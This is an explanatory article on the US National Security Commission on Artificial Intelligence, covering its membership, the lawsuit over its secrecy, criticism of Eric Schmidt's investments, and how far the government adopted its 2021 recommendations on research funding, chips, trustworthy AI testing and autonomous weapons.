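# The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence: its members, its 2021 report and its successor

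## How the commission was set up and who served on it

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary US federal body that advised Congress and the President on what advances in AI meant for national security. Congress created it in 2018, and it closed on 1 October 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Congress and the executive branch had already begun to act on the commission's advice by the time it published its final report on 1 March 2021. Critics complained that it met in private for its first year and that several members worked for, or held investments in, companies that stood to gain from its advice.

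### What Congress asked for

Congress sets up a commission like this when it wants outside advice on a subject that no single committee or agency is responsible for. It writes the commission's questions into law, funds a staff, sets a date for the report and lets the commission expire. The members can only make recommendations.

Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets US defence policy. McFadden (2019), the federal judge in a suit over the commission's records, set out its terms in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Congress made it an independent body within the executive branch, outside any department, and funded it with $10 million from the Department of Defense (DoD) budget. The preface to the commission's *Final Report*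 lists the nine subjects that the law told it to examine: national competitiveness, the means of keeping a technological lead, international trends, investment in research, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, data standards and the future course of AI.

Congress wanted a first report within 180 days, an interim report in August 2019 and a final one before the commission expired in October 2020. The first two came late, in July and November 2019. The commission did not start work until 11 March 2019, seven months after President Trump signed the law and after the first deadline had passed. That April the chair and the executive director agreed to seek more time and settled on March 2021 as the new end date, in an email exchange that later became public (Schmidt and Bajraktari, 2019, *Request for the extension of the Commission's mandate*). The executive director's reasons were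 partly political, as the extra months would let the commission present its findings to whichever administration took office in January 2021. Congress granted the commission a full extra year.

### The fifteen commissioners

The Trump administration's Secretary of Defense appointed two of the fifteen members and its Secretary of Commerce appointed one. The chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees each appointed one of the other twelve. Republicans chaired all six committees in November 2018, when the appointments were due, and each party in Congress chose six commissioners. The Pentagon declined to discuss the membership, but the trade publication Inside Defense reconstructed it from congressional records in early 2019.

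| Commissioner | Post at the time | Who made the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Former chief executive of Google; chair of the Defense Innovation Board | Rep. Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy secretary of defense; owner of a defence consultancy | Sen. Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
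| Steve Chien | Head of the AI group, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
| Mignon Clyburn | Former member of the Federal Communications Commission | Rep. Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
| Chris Darby | Head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund | Sen. Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
| Ken Ford | Chief executive, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Sen. Bill Nelson (D), Senate Commerce |
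| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Director, Microsoft Research Labs | Rep. Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners; founder of In-Q-Tel | Secretary of Commerce |
| William Mark | Head of computer science research, SRI International | Secretary of Defense |
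| Jason Matheny | Former director of the intelligence agencies' research arm; then head of a Georgetown University policy centre | Sen. Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
| Katharina McFarland | Former assistant secretary of defense for acquisition | Sen. Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | Secretary of Defense |

Warner first chose Martin Heinrich, a sitting senator, but the Senate Ethics Committee advised that he could not serve, so Darby took the seat.

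Four of the fifteen (Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore) held senior posts at companies that sell cloud or AI services to the government. A looser count adds Schmidt, Louie and Mark, for a total of seven. Schmidt remained a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company, until 2020, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Eric Schmidt*, a critical profile. Louie sat on technical advisory boards at Google and the arms maker Lockheed Martin, and Mark's employer does contract research for federal agencies. When Catz and Jassy took their seats, Oracle and Amazon were on opposite sides of a court case over a very large Pentagon cloud programme.

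In 2018 a few companies employed many of the people who had built large AI systems, and a panel without them would have known less. But the appointers made little effort to balance them. Nobody on the panel came from a civil liberties group, and Clyburn, a former communications regulator, was probably the closest to a representative of consumers.

### The staff

Yll (also spelled Ylli) Bajraktari ran the commission day to day as executive director. He had served under Work at the Pentagon and was then chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, President Trump's second national security adviser. The commission's *Staff List* shows Michael Gable as chief of staff and Michael Lueptow as general counsel. It lists 29 people under research and analysis, including Justin Lynch, a director, and three serving officers: an Air Force colonel, an Army lieutenant colonel and a Navy captain.

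Some of these people were on loan from federal departments, which Bajraktari thanked in *Letter from the Executive Director* for detailing civilian and military personnel to the commission. He also thanked volunteers and interns. Borrowed staff gave the small commission knowledge that it could not have hired in two years, but it also meant that the departments due to receive the advice had supplied some of the people who drafted it. The outside contributors were a wider group that included Paul Scharre and Heather Roff, who had both written on autonomous weapons, and Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI policy whose newsletter Schmidt had forwarded to Work and Bajraktari in May 2019.

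### The lawsuit over secrecy

Two open-government laws were at issue. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for records it already holds. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires outside advisory bodies to announce their meetings in advance, admit the public and publish their papers without waiting for a request. In its first months the commission met in private without advance notice and did not publish its papers.

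The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group in Washington, first asked DoD for the commission's records in February 2019. DoD refused to expedite the request. In September EPIC applied to the commission itself, received only an acknowledgement, and sued sixteen days later. EPIC said the commission had by then held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing any notices, agendas or minutes. The court refused EPIC an emergency order because the group had not shown irreparable harm, but it told both sides to argue promptly whether the Freedom of Information Act covered the commission.

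In December 2019 McFadden held that the act applied to the commission. The act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used almost exactly those words in section 1051. He also noted that the same NDAA created a second advisory body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, and expressly exempted it from the act, so the drafters knew how to grant an exemption when they wanted one. The government's lawyers argued that a purely advisory body should be exempt, as some White House units are. McFadden answered that those precedents concerned the President's own staff, and the commission was not in the White House. EPIC (2019) reported that at a hearing later that month he ordered briefs on open meetings, and the government promised DoD's records within four to six weeks.

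The government then argued instead that a body that counted as an agency under one law could not also be an advisory committee under the other. In June 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* also rejected that argument, finding that the commission could be subject to both laws because the first covers existing records and the second covers future meetings. The government also invoked an exception for committees made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. Commissioners were legally federal employees, but McFadden, again the judge, found that they were temporary and intermittent ones. They had other jobs, met in full session every other month and served a body with a fixed closing date. Accepting the exception would have let any agency avoid the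 law by putting private citizens on the payroll for a few days. He dismissed some of EPIC's claims on jurisdictional grounds but ordered the commission to give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records.

By March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence could report that it had held five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, released more than 2,500 pages to requesters and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. The commissioners presented this record as evidence of their commitment to transparency, but that gives them too much credit, because the law required the open meetings and the government had fought that requirement in court.

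The released emails are heavily redacted, but they show how early the commission was working with Congress on legislation. In April 2019, three months before the first report, the Senate minority leader, Chuck Schumer, sent Schmidt a draft bill that would put $100 billion over five years into a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation. Schmidt asked the commission's staff to draft a written reply. In May Matheny told his fellow commissioners that Heinrich, the senator who had been unable to join them, was about to introduce a $2.2 billion AI bill with Senator Rob Portman and was collecting endorsements. Schmidt thought they should presumably offer strong support. After a briefing for Senate staff in June, Schmidt and Work thanked the aides who had hosted it and called them "our most important customer". None of this is improper for a body that exists to advise Congress,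 but it is the kind of contact that EPIC had been asking to see.

### Schmidt's investments and his contacts in China

Advisers who keep their private jobs usually serve as special government employees, part-time officials who are still subject to conflict-of-interest rules. In a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) wrote that the Defense Department requires members of its advisory committees to disclose their financial interests and to sign a statement disqualifying themselves from particular matters that affect those interests. Taking part "personally and substantially" in such a matter is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

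The ban applies only to a "particular matter". Federal ethics regulations exclude broad policy choices that affect a large and varied group of people, but a matter that concerns one identifiable industry can count. The ban would plainly cover a commissioner who steered a contract to a company they partly owned. It is much less clear whether it covers advising the government to spend more on AI research, as the commission did, and Warren's complaint is mostly about advice of that sort.

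Her letter drew on press investigations by CNBC, Protocol and ProPublica. According to Protocol, Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies, and his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed companies that won federal contracts while he chaired the commission and the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. One was Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for up to $950 million of work on a battle management system. That figure is a ceiling on possible orders, so the company may have received less. Another was Duality Technologies, which had contracts with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Warren argued that the commission's recommendations could send public money to businesses in which its chair had a stake. The commission itself awarded no contracts, and she did not allege that it had influenced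 these.

Other tallies of Schmidt's investments are larger but harder to use. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* cited a count of at least 57 AI start-ups with money from funds that Schmidt ran or had a stake in. Seven of the start-ups had won government contracts or support. The count is not limited to his years as chair. Winters's *Playing Both Sides* (2022), an analysis for EPIC, listed several holdings, including a 20% stake in the hedge fund D.E. Shaw and an investment in SandboxAQ. Alphabet spun off SandboxAQ only in March 2022, after the commission had closed, so that investment is not evidence of a conflict during the commission's work.

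Accounts of the affair sometimes confuse disclosure to the government with disclosure to the public. CNBC had found that Schmidt personally invested in Beacon, a company that uses AI in freight logistics. Schmidt had declared that investment to the government, as Warren acknowledged, but the public learned of its connection with his advisory work only in 2022.

*Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, published emails about Schmidt's plans to visit China, following a freedom of information request. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures, his private philanthropic venture, emailed the official account of a research director at the commission and copied in Bajraktari. The employee asked for ideas for people in AI whom Schmidt might meet on a trip to China that November "in a personal capacity". The research director replied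 the same day, happy to help, and the employee then assigned tasks, including a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing. In China Schmidt dined with Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor and former head of Google China. He also met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and appeared at a round table with Neil Shen of Sequoia Capital China.

Talking to people in Chinese AI was well within the commission's subject, and staff help would have been routine on an official trip. But this trip was described as being in a "personal capacity", and special government employees may not have subordinates use official time on private business. It is unclear whether that happened, because the names of the people who received the tasks are blacked out and the emails do not show what advice, if any, the commission's staff gave.

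The same group found in tax filings that a Schmidt family foundation put nearly $17 million in 2019 into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. Two years later, the commission's final report cited Hillhouse as an example of the competition the West faced. The investment fits poorly with the charge that Schmidt shaped the report to suit his portfolio, since an investor who expected to profit from Chinese AI would have had little reason to urge Washington to outspend China, but it does undercut his public warnings about China. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which he founded after the commission closed, declined to comment on the findings, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

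Neither Warren nor the two advocacy groups cited a finding by any court, inspector general or ethics office that Schmidt had broken a rule. All 15 commissioners agreed to the final report, which limits how much of it can be attributed to Schmidt's holdings, though at least four of the others had employers with a similar interest in federal spending on AI. Information about recusals would help settle the matter. Warren asked DoD for it, and also asked about any ethics waivers and any advice to Schmidt to sell his stake in Beacon. She may have written to the wrong department, since the commission was funded by DoD but was not part of it. Schmidt's financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far more than any other commissioner's, and Winters reported that the government withheld all of it from EPIC.

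## The strategy in the 2021 final report and what the government adopted

The commission's plan to pay for new chip factories came closer to full adoption than the other large proposals in its final report. Congress never approved a research budget near the size the commission requested, and the government created neither the proposed White House council nor the proposed digital academy.

### Advice before the final report

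In their interim report of November 2019, the commissioners set out 27 preliminary judgments and seven principles, all too general to write into law. In the principles, they called leadership in AI a national security priority and said there was an urgent need to adopt it for defence. They asked companies and officials to share responsibility for the country's security and named talent as the most important driver of progress. They also committed themselves to free inquiry, the rule of law and the view that ethics and strategic necessity are compatible.

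Detailed proposals followed in memos published in March, July and October 2020. In the March memo, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commissioners explained that Congress would write the year's defence law and budget long before their final report was ready, and they promised new recommendations every quarter. Both this memo and October's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* included a funding table and an appendix of draft legislation, so a congressional aide could copy a proposal straight into a bill.

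In March the commissioners asked Congress to double non-defence AI research funding to $2 billion for fiscal year 2021. They noted that federal funding for computer science had grown by 12.7% in five years, while the number of tenure-track university posts in the field had grown by 118%. They also proposed a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers who could not afford their own, starting with a task force and a pilot. They wanted the Pentagon to have a steering committee on emerging technology, co-chaired by the second-ranking officials of DoD and of national intelligence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They also wanted the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then DoD's main AI office, to report directly to the Secretary of Defense.

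Congress put modified versions of these ideas from the March memo into the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, which it passed on 1 January 2021 over President Trump's veto. The act let the Secretary of Defense set up the steering committee, but without the intelligence agencies, and had the head of the AI center report to the deputy secretary.

The research provisions have more mixed origins. The same law contained the National AI Initiative Act, which set up a White House office to coordinate AI research, created the task force on the research resource and authorised more spending. But that act had also been a separate House bill, H.R. 6216, and the House Science Committee (2026) still cites it by that number. University researchers had also campaigned for a shared computing resource.

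### The argument of the final report

The final report ran to 756 pages and contained hundreds of recommendations, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). Eight of its 16 chapters cover defence, intelligence and the government's own use of AI, and the other eight cover economic and technological competition.

The final report begins with the claim that AI will change military and economic power. The commissioners borrowed Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields", but thought even electricity was too modest a comparison. A machine that perceives and decides faster than a person is an advantage in almost any activity, and human operators alone could not keep up with drone swarms or cyber attacks at machine speed.

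The second premise concerns China, which Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. The letter also took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. The commission's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* was more measured, acknowledging that the United States was still ahead in the leading indexes, though by a shrinking margin.

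Third, the commission argued that the US government was unprepared. Total federal research funding had fallen from a peak above 2% of GDP to 0.7% in 2018. Several White House offices shared responsibility for technology policy, and only the President and Vice President could settle disputes between them. DoD had some promising AI projects but lacked the staff, data and networks to use AI widely.

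The commissioners concluded that the government had to reorganise itself and spend much more, and soon. They described their recommendations as "interlocking" and wanted the government to adopt them together.

The strategy's argument is weak where it assumes that federal action would decide who led in AI. Companies were already doing much of the most advanced work in 2021, and the commissioners themselves observed that the government put in few resources by comparison. They still thought public money mattered, because only a few large companies and powerful states could afford the biggest breakthroughs, and because companies might neglect research that national security required, such as methods for testing AI systems and protecting them from attack.

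### Readiness by 2025

The commissioners wanted DoD and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defined this, for the military, as service members having basic digital skills and access to the infrastructure and software for using AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The definition includes no numbers, such as a share of troops trained or units equipped, so there is no strict way to test whether DoD has met it. By the end of 2021, DoD was to set performance goals for AI and settle the design of a network that all the armed services could use.

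DoD made some of the changes. In February 2022 it merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with its data and digital offices under a single chief. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a service that offered commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff. Congress ordered DoD to set the performance goals, but they started late because President Biden signed the law only in the last week of 2021.

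Audits by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, were less favourable. In January 2023 the office found that DoD had still not identified which existing systems would form part of its joint command network, a year after the commission's deadline for the design. That June it reported that DoD had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. In December 2023 it found that DoD had not defined its AI workforce, so the department could not say who belonged to it or how many more people it needed. The last finding is the most damaging, because the commission had called the talent shortage the greatest obstacle to readiness.

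The auditors did not measure DoD against the commission's target, and they reported at least two years before the end of 2025, so DoD may have caught up on some points by then. It probably still missed the target as the commissioners had defined it. Most staff could open an AI tool by the end of 2025, but the commissioners had wanted AI in routine use across operations. In January 2026, DoD issued a new strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force, which suggests that its leaders did not think the job was done.

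### The council, the academy and green cards

The commissioners wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the Vice President and run day to day by a new presidential assistant. The council would reconcile the positions of the existing security, economic and science offices and write a national technology strategy. NSCAI (2021) included the text of an executive order, ready for a president to sign.

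President Biden did not create the council, and President Trump kept the work in an existing office. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the White House was coordinating its AI plan across the government, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. This provides some of the central direction the commissioners wanted, but through one of the offices that the council was supposed to coordinate.

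The commissioners proposed $40 million to start a US Digital Service Academy, a university that would train technologists for civilian government much as West Point trains army officers. They also proposed a civilian National Digital Reserve Corps, at $16 million a year, in which people from industry and universities would work part-time for the government. Members of two House subcommittees spent much of a hearing in March 2021 on these workforce plans and seemed receptive.

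In the NDAA for fiscal year 2023, Congress created a smaller program with a similar name, the "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" within DoD, which gives scholarships to students at existing universities in return for government service. Bills to create the reserve corps were introduced in 2021 and 2023 but did not pass. The US Tech Force, which the Trump administration announced in December 2025, has a similar purpose to the corps, but it employs technologists full time and places them in agencies for about two years.

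The immigration proposals did worse. The commission proposed doubling the number of employment-based green cards, which give permanent residence, and creating visas for entrepreneurs. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* described a plan to give a green card to everyone who earned a doctorate in AI at an accredited US university, but the commission's proposal covered doctorates in all the sciences, engineering and mathematics. In February 2022 the House passed a bill that would have exempted such graduates from the annual limits, but negotiators dropped the provision before the bill became law. In September 2025 President Trump instead imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B visa, the main temporary visa for skilled workers.

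### Research money

The largest sums in the final report were for research. The commissioners wanted Congress to double funding for non-defence AI research every year, from $2 billion in fiscal year 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, according to NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*. More than half of the five-year total of $62 billion would have come in the last year. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) put actual spending in 2020 at about $1 billion, so the commissioners were asking for a 32-fold rise in six years.

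Schmidt and Work's letter gives a different figure, $40 billion "to expand and democratize federal AI R&D", without explaining how they reached it. It is most likely a yearly rate, since the five-year total is larger. The funding table also lists $8 billion a year for AI research at DoD, which brings the $32 billion to $40 billion. AIP, a physics organisation that reports on science policy, wrote that DoD's budget was to reach $8 billion by 2025, so both budgets would have been at their full yearly amounts in 2026.

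The cost of the whole programme is less certain. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) put it at more than $170 billion over several years and called the requests "aspirational". That total double-counts some money because it adds $51 billion for a proposed National Technology Foundation to the $62 billion for AI research, part of which the foundation would have spent. It also omits some money because it includes DoD's $8 billion for only one year.

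The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives official figures for recent years. The table below shows the sum of its figures for AI programmes and for the AI-related parts of other programmes, minus the defence department's share.

| Fiscal year | Commission's target | Non-defence AI research | Share of target |
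|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion (actual) | 39% |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimate) | 21% |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (president's request) | 7% |

Final spending for 2026 may well exceed the request, as it often does in this field. If it stayed at the 2025 level, it would be about a tenth of the target.

In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group led by Schumer revived the target, proposing at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation, though *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* pointed out that the senators had no plan to pay for it. Congress did not provide the money. Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024) complained that spending was far below the target.

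Private money grew much faster. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, put private US investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, over three times what the commissioners wanted from the government in 2026. It argued that private money does not replace public research, because companies concentrate on products and underinvest in subjects such as privacy, cybersecurity and interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs. The missing federal money has probably mattered less to the national lead than the commissioners feared, and more to research that companies have little reason to fund.

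The government set up some of the recommended research institutions in reduced form. The National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with computing time from companies and federal agencies, but a bill to make it permanent failed in the 118th Congress. The commissioners also wanted to add 30 national AI research institutes to the 15 then open or planned, but NSF had funded 25 in total by mid-2023.

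The commissioners wanted an independent National Technology Foundation with $20 billion a year by 2026. Congress instead wrote a technology directorate within NSF into law in 2022. The directorate originated in the Endless Frontier Act, a bill that Schumer and Senator Todd Young introduced in May 2020, well before the final report.

### Chips and export controls

The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to have more than one domestic source of them. American companies designed many of the best chips, but a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles from China, made the vast majority of them. Schmidt and Work put the cost of reviving domestic production at "perhaps $35 billion". The items in the funding table total $34 billion, with $15 billion in grants for factories and $19 billion for research, packaging and a National Semiconductor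 Technology Center. The commissioners also wanted a 40% tax credit for investment in chip plants, which that total excludes.

Congress had already authorised factory grants and the semiconductor center in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, but it did not fund them until the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The act provided $39 billion in grants, $13 billion for research and a 25% tax credit, according to the trade association SIA (2024). Factory grants were therefore more than twice what the commissioners had proposed, while research funding was about two-thirds of what they wanted. The credit applied to investments through the end of 2026, according to ITIF's *Extend the Semiconductor Sector Investment Credit* (2024). Congress raised it to 35% in 2025, close to the commission's figure.

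Much of this would probably have happened without the commission. Chip companies had lobbied for the same programme, and a shortage of chips for cars in 2021 gave Congress a separate reason to act. The commissioners contributed a national security argument for the programme and an estimate of its cost.

Companies responded with large plans for new plants. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) estimated that the plans could bring the US share of the most advanced chip production to nearly 30% by 2032, if companies carry them all out. Government chip research has been less steady. *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, a policy proposal, described delays in setting up the center and reported that the government had dismissed two-thirds of the staff who oversaw chip research programmes.

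The lead over China is harder to judge. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, while Taiwan's TSMC was producing 3-nanometre chips, about two generations ahead. The gap the commissioners wanted therefore existed, but the company in the lead was Taiwanese. Oxman (2026), in industry testimony to Congress, still put the United States ahead overall but warned that China planned to invest $142 billion in its chip industry, $67 billion more than the support in the CHIPS and Science Act.

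Alongside the subsidies, the commissioners wanted the United States and its allies to restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of these machines and of the most powerful AI chips. It acted before persuading allies to follow. Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the essential machines, tightened their own rules in 2023. The machine controls closely follow the commission's advice. The controls on finished AI chips went further, and the government has since loosened them. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip from its previous generation, to approved customers in China.

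### The dispute over a race with China

Inside Defense observed that the commissioners framed most of their findings in terms of competition with China. Supporters thought this was realistic. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, had praised the interim report for its "clear-eyed recognition" of strategic competition with China and Russia.

The researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had criticized this way of thinking in 2018, before the commission began work. They argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because each side treats the other's progress as a reason to hurry and is tempted to skimp on safety. They also argued that officials who expect to win or lose find it harder to cooperate on risks that both countries face. Paul Scharre, one of the commission's outside contributors, denied in 2021 that there was an AI arms race in the usual sense,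 because military spending on AI was still small, but he too worried that rivals would put poorly tested systems into service. Schmidt's investments in AI companies gave critics another reason for suspicion.

The commissioners had anticipated some of this criticism. They wrote that China's advances in AI would not concern them as a security matter if its government were not authoritarian. They rejected a state-directed economy and a general break with Chinese science, and proposed "targeted disentanglement" only in sensitive sectors. They also wanted a regular, high-level dialogue with China on emerging technology, where the two governments could raise concerns and look for joint projects on problems such as climate change.

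This is a good answer to the charge that they wanted to cut all ties, but a weaker answer to the charge of haste. The commissioners proposed more testing and research on reliability, but they also told the government that AI confers "significant first-mover advantages" and gave DoD less than five years to get ready. The government was also quicker to adopt the competitive half of their China policy. It had chip subsidies and export controls in place by October 2022, while the first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and had no second round before President Biden left office.

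## The recommendations on trustworthy AI and autonomous weapons

The commissioners wanted the government to adopt AI quickly, but only to rely on a system once officials had good evidence that it worked. Chapter 7 of the final report sets out what that evidence should be, chapter 8 covers surveillance and policing, and chapter 4 covers weapons. The government came closest to carrying out the proposal for a public pledge that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It made less progress on the new testing methods that much of the other advice depended on.

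### Justified confidence

The commission's standard for trustworthy AI was "justified confidence". NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* takes the term from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international engineering standard on assurance for systems and software. That standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence", and the more heavily people depend on a system, the stronger those grounds must be. Software that sorts archive photographs could therefore go into service with weaker evidence than software that picks out targets.

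The commissioners left officials to decide, case by case, how much confidence in an AI system was enough, rather than setting a fixed threshold. This lets the standard fit very different systems but makes it hard to enforce, because an official under pressure to field a system can simply judge the evidence sufficient.

### From stress testing to daily use

The advice in chapter 7 covers five areas: robustness, teamwork between people and AI, testing, leadership and accountability. It would apply, for example, to an image classifier that searches drone footage for missile launchers.

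Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working when conditions change or an enemy interferes. AI systems are often brittle near the limits of their competence, which developers find hard to predict. The commissioners wanted more federal research on robustness, security and ways to make a system's workings understandable. They also wanted experts from several fields to assess each system's risks, and engineers to build in checks on the data entering and leaving each AI component so that errors would not spread.

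Testing and evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) checks whether a system meets its specification and works in its intended use. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of an appendix to the final report, describes good TEVV practice in detail. For a classifier that detects launchers in footage, testers would measure false positives (ordinary lorries flagged as launchers) and false negatives (launchers missed) on footage typical of the area where it will operate. They would then vary the footage in realistic ways, such as changing the light, and a red team would try to fool the classifier.

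Both error rates matter because launchers are rare. If 10 of the 10,000 vehicles in the footage are launchers, a classifier that misses 10% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles will find nine launchers and raise about 100 false alarms. More than nine in ten of its alerts will be wrong.

Analysts may start to ignore alerts if they see many false alarms, or stop checking them if the classifier is more accurate. The commissioners therefore wanted better ways to measure how people perform when working with AI, training across each organisation, and clear policies on which tasks belong to people. They also proposed a long-term research programme at the national security laboratories on teamwork between people and AI.

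The commissioners judged that tests designed for older systems could not provide enough assurance for AI, and that agencies had no common measures of trustworthiness. They called for "an entirely new type of TEVV" (test and evaluation, verification and validation). Under their recommendations, DoD would test continuously, share testing tools across the department and update its test ranges. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would supply metrics and keep them current.

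Once the classifier was in use, engineers would monitor its performance for signs that the footage no longer resembled its training data, and would retest it before using it somewhere new. They would also have to test it in combination with other software, because programs that each pass their own tests might still fail when linked together. Horvitz and colleagues described a classifier whose output goes to a program that ranks targets, which feeds a program that matches targets with weapons.

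Performance records would also help hold people accountable. Agencies had told the commission that they did not have enough visibility into their own systems, and vendors wanted clearer rules on what to record. The commissioners proposed audits, reviews of the riskiest systems, channels for staff to report irresponsible development, and an appeals process for people affected by a system's actions. In 2021, only DoD had an official dedicated to responsible AI. The commissioners wanted a full-time senior official for this in every national security agency and armed service, with a standing group of outside experts to advise them.

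### Privacy and civil rights

If the same classifier searched for people at a border or a protest, its mistakes could deprive someone of their liberty. NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* warned that AI can combine scattered records to reveal a person's movements and habits, and that private companies hold much of this data. It also noted that some facial recognition systems were much less accurate for women and people of colour than for white men.

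They proposed five steps:

- using AI tools to audit the government's own conduct
- telling the public more about how agencies use AI
- testing systems for privacy and fairness, including after deployment
- giving affected people due process and a means of redress
- strengthening the bodies that oversee the agencies

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) noted that the recommended tools included risk and impact assessments before the government used a system. The commissioners also wanted independent centres to test systems, and a task force on the gaps in privacy and civil liberties protection.

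The commission chose not to define every acceptable and unacceptable use of AI, and insisted that intelligence and law enforcement agencies must remain able to develop and use it. It therefore recommended safeguards for how agencies use facial recognition, and left others to decide whether they should use it.

### What the government did about testing and oversight

In January 2021, two months before the final report, Congress ordered NIST to write an AI risk framework. NIST published the framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and sets out how an organisation should identify, measure and manage AI risks, but gives no thresholds that a system must meet. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

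NIST also gained a testing centre in 2023, when the Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute there. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It tests advanced commercial models, largely for security risks such as help with cyber attacks, but the commissioners had proposed centres to test the government's own systems for their effects on Americans.

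Impact assessments fared better. Since 2024, rules from the White House budget office have required civilian agencies to assess high-risk AI, test it before use and let people appeal. The Trump administration kept most of these duties in its April 2025 version. The rules exclude national security systems, for which President Biden issued a separate framework in October 2024.

DoD's AI office built shared software tools for testing models, and the department published a responsible AI strategy in June 2022. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons to shrink from 94 staff to 46. His AI strategy of January 2026 dismissed the older approach to responsible AI as "utopian idealism" and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning systems that do not fully follow their users' intentions.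 This is nearly the reverse of justified confidence, which requires evidence that a system works before people rely on it.

The commissioners also wanted a stronger Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). PCLOB's *History and Mission* describes it as an independent, bipartisan agency of five members that checks whether counterterrorism measures respect civil liberties. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members, which left the board with one member and no quorum. According to a notice in PCLOB's *Oversight Reports*, the board's past findings no longer apply where they conflict with executive orders Trump has issued since returning to office.

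### Four judgments on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and strike targets without further human action. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners reached four judgments:

1. Armed forces can use properly designed and tested autonomous weapons lawfully, provided a human commander or operator authorises their use.
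2. DoD's existing procedures can ensure that American weapons of this kind are safe, reliable and lawful in use.
3. There is little evidence that rivals have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The United States should not support a global ban.

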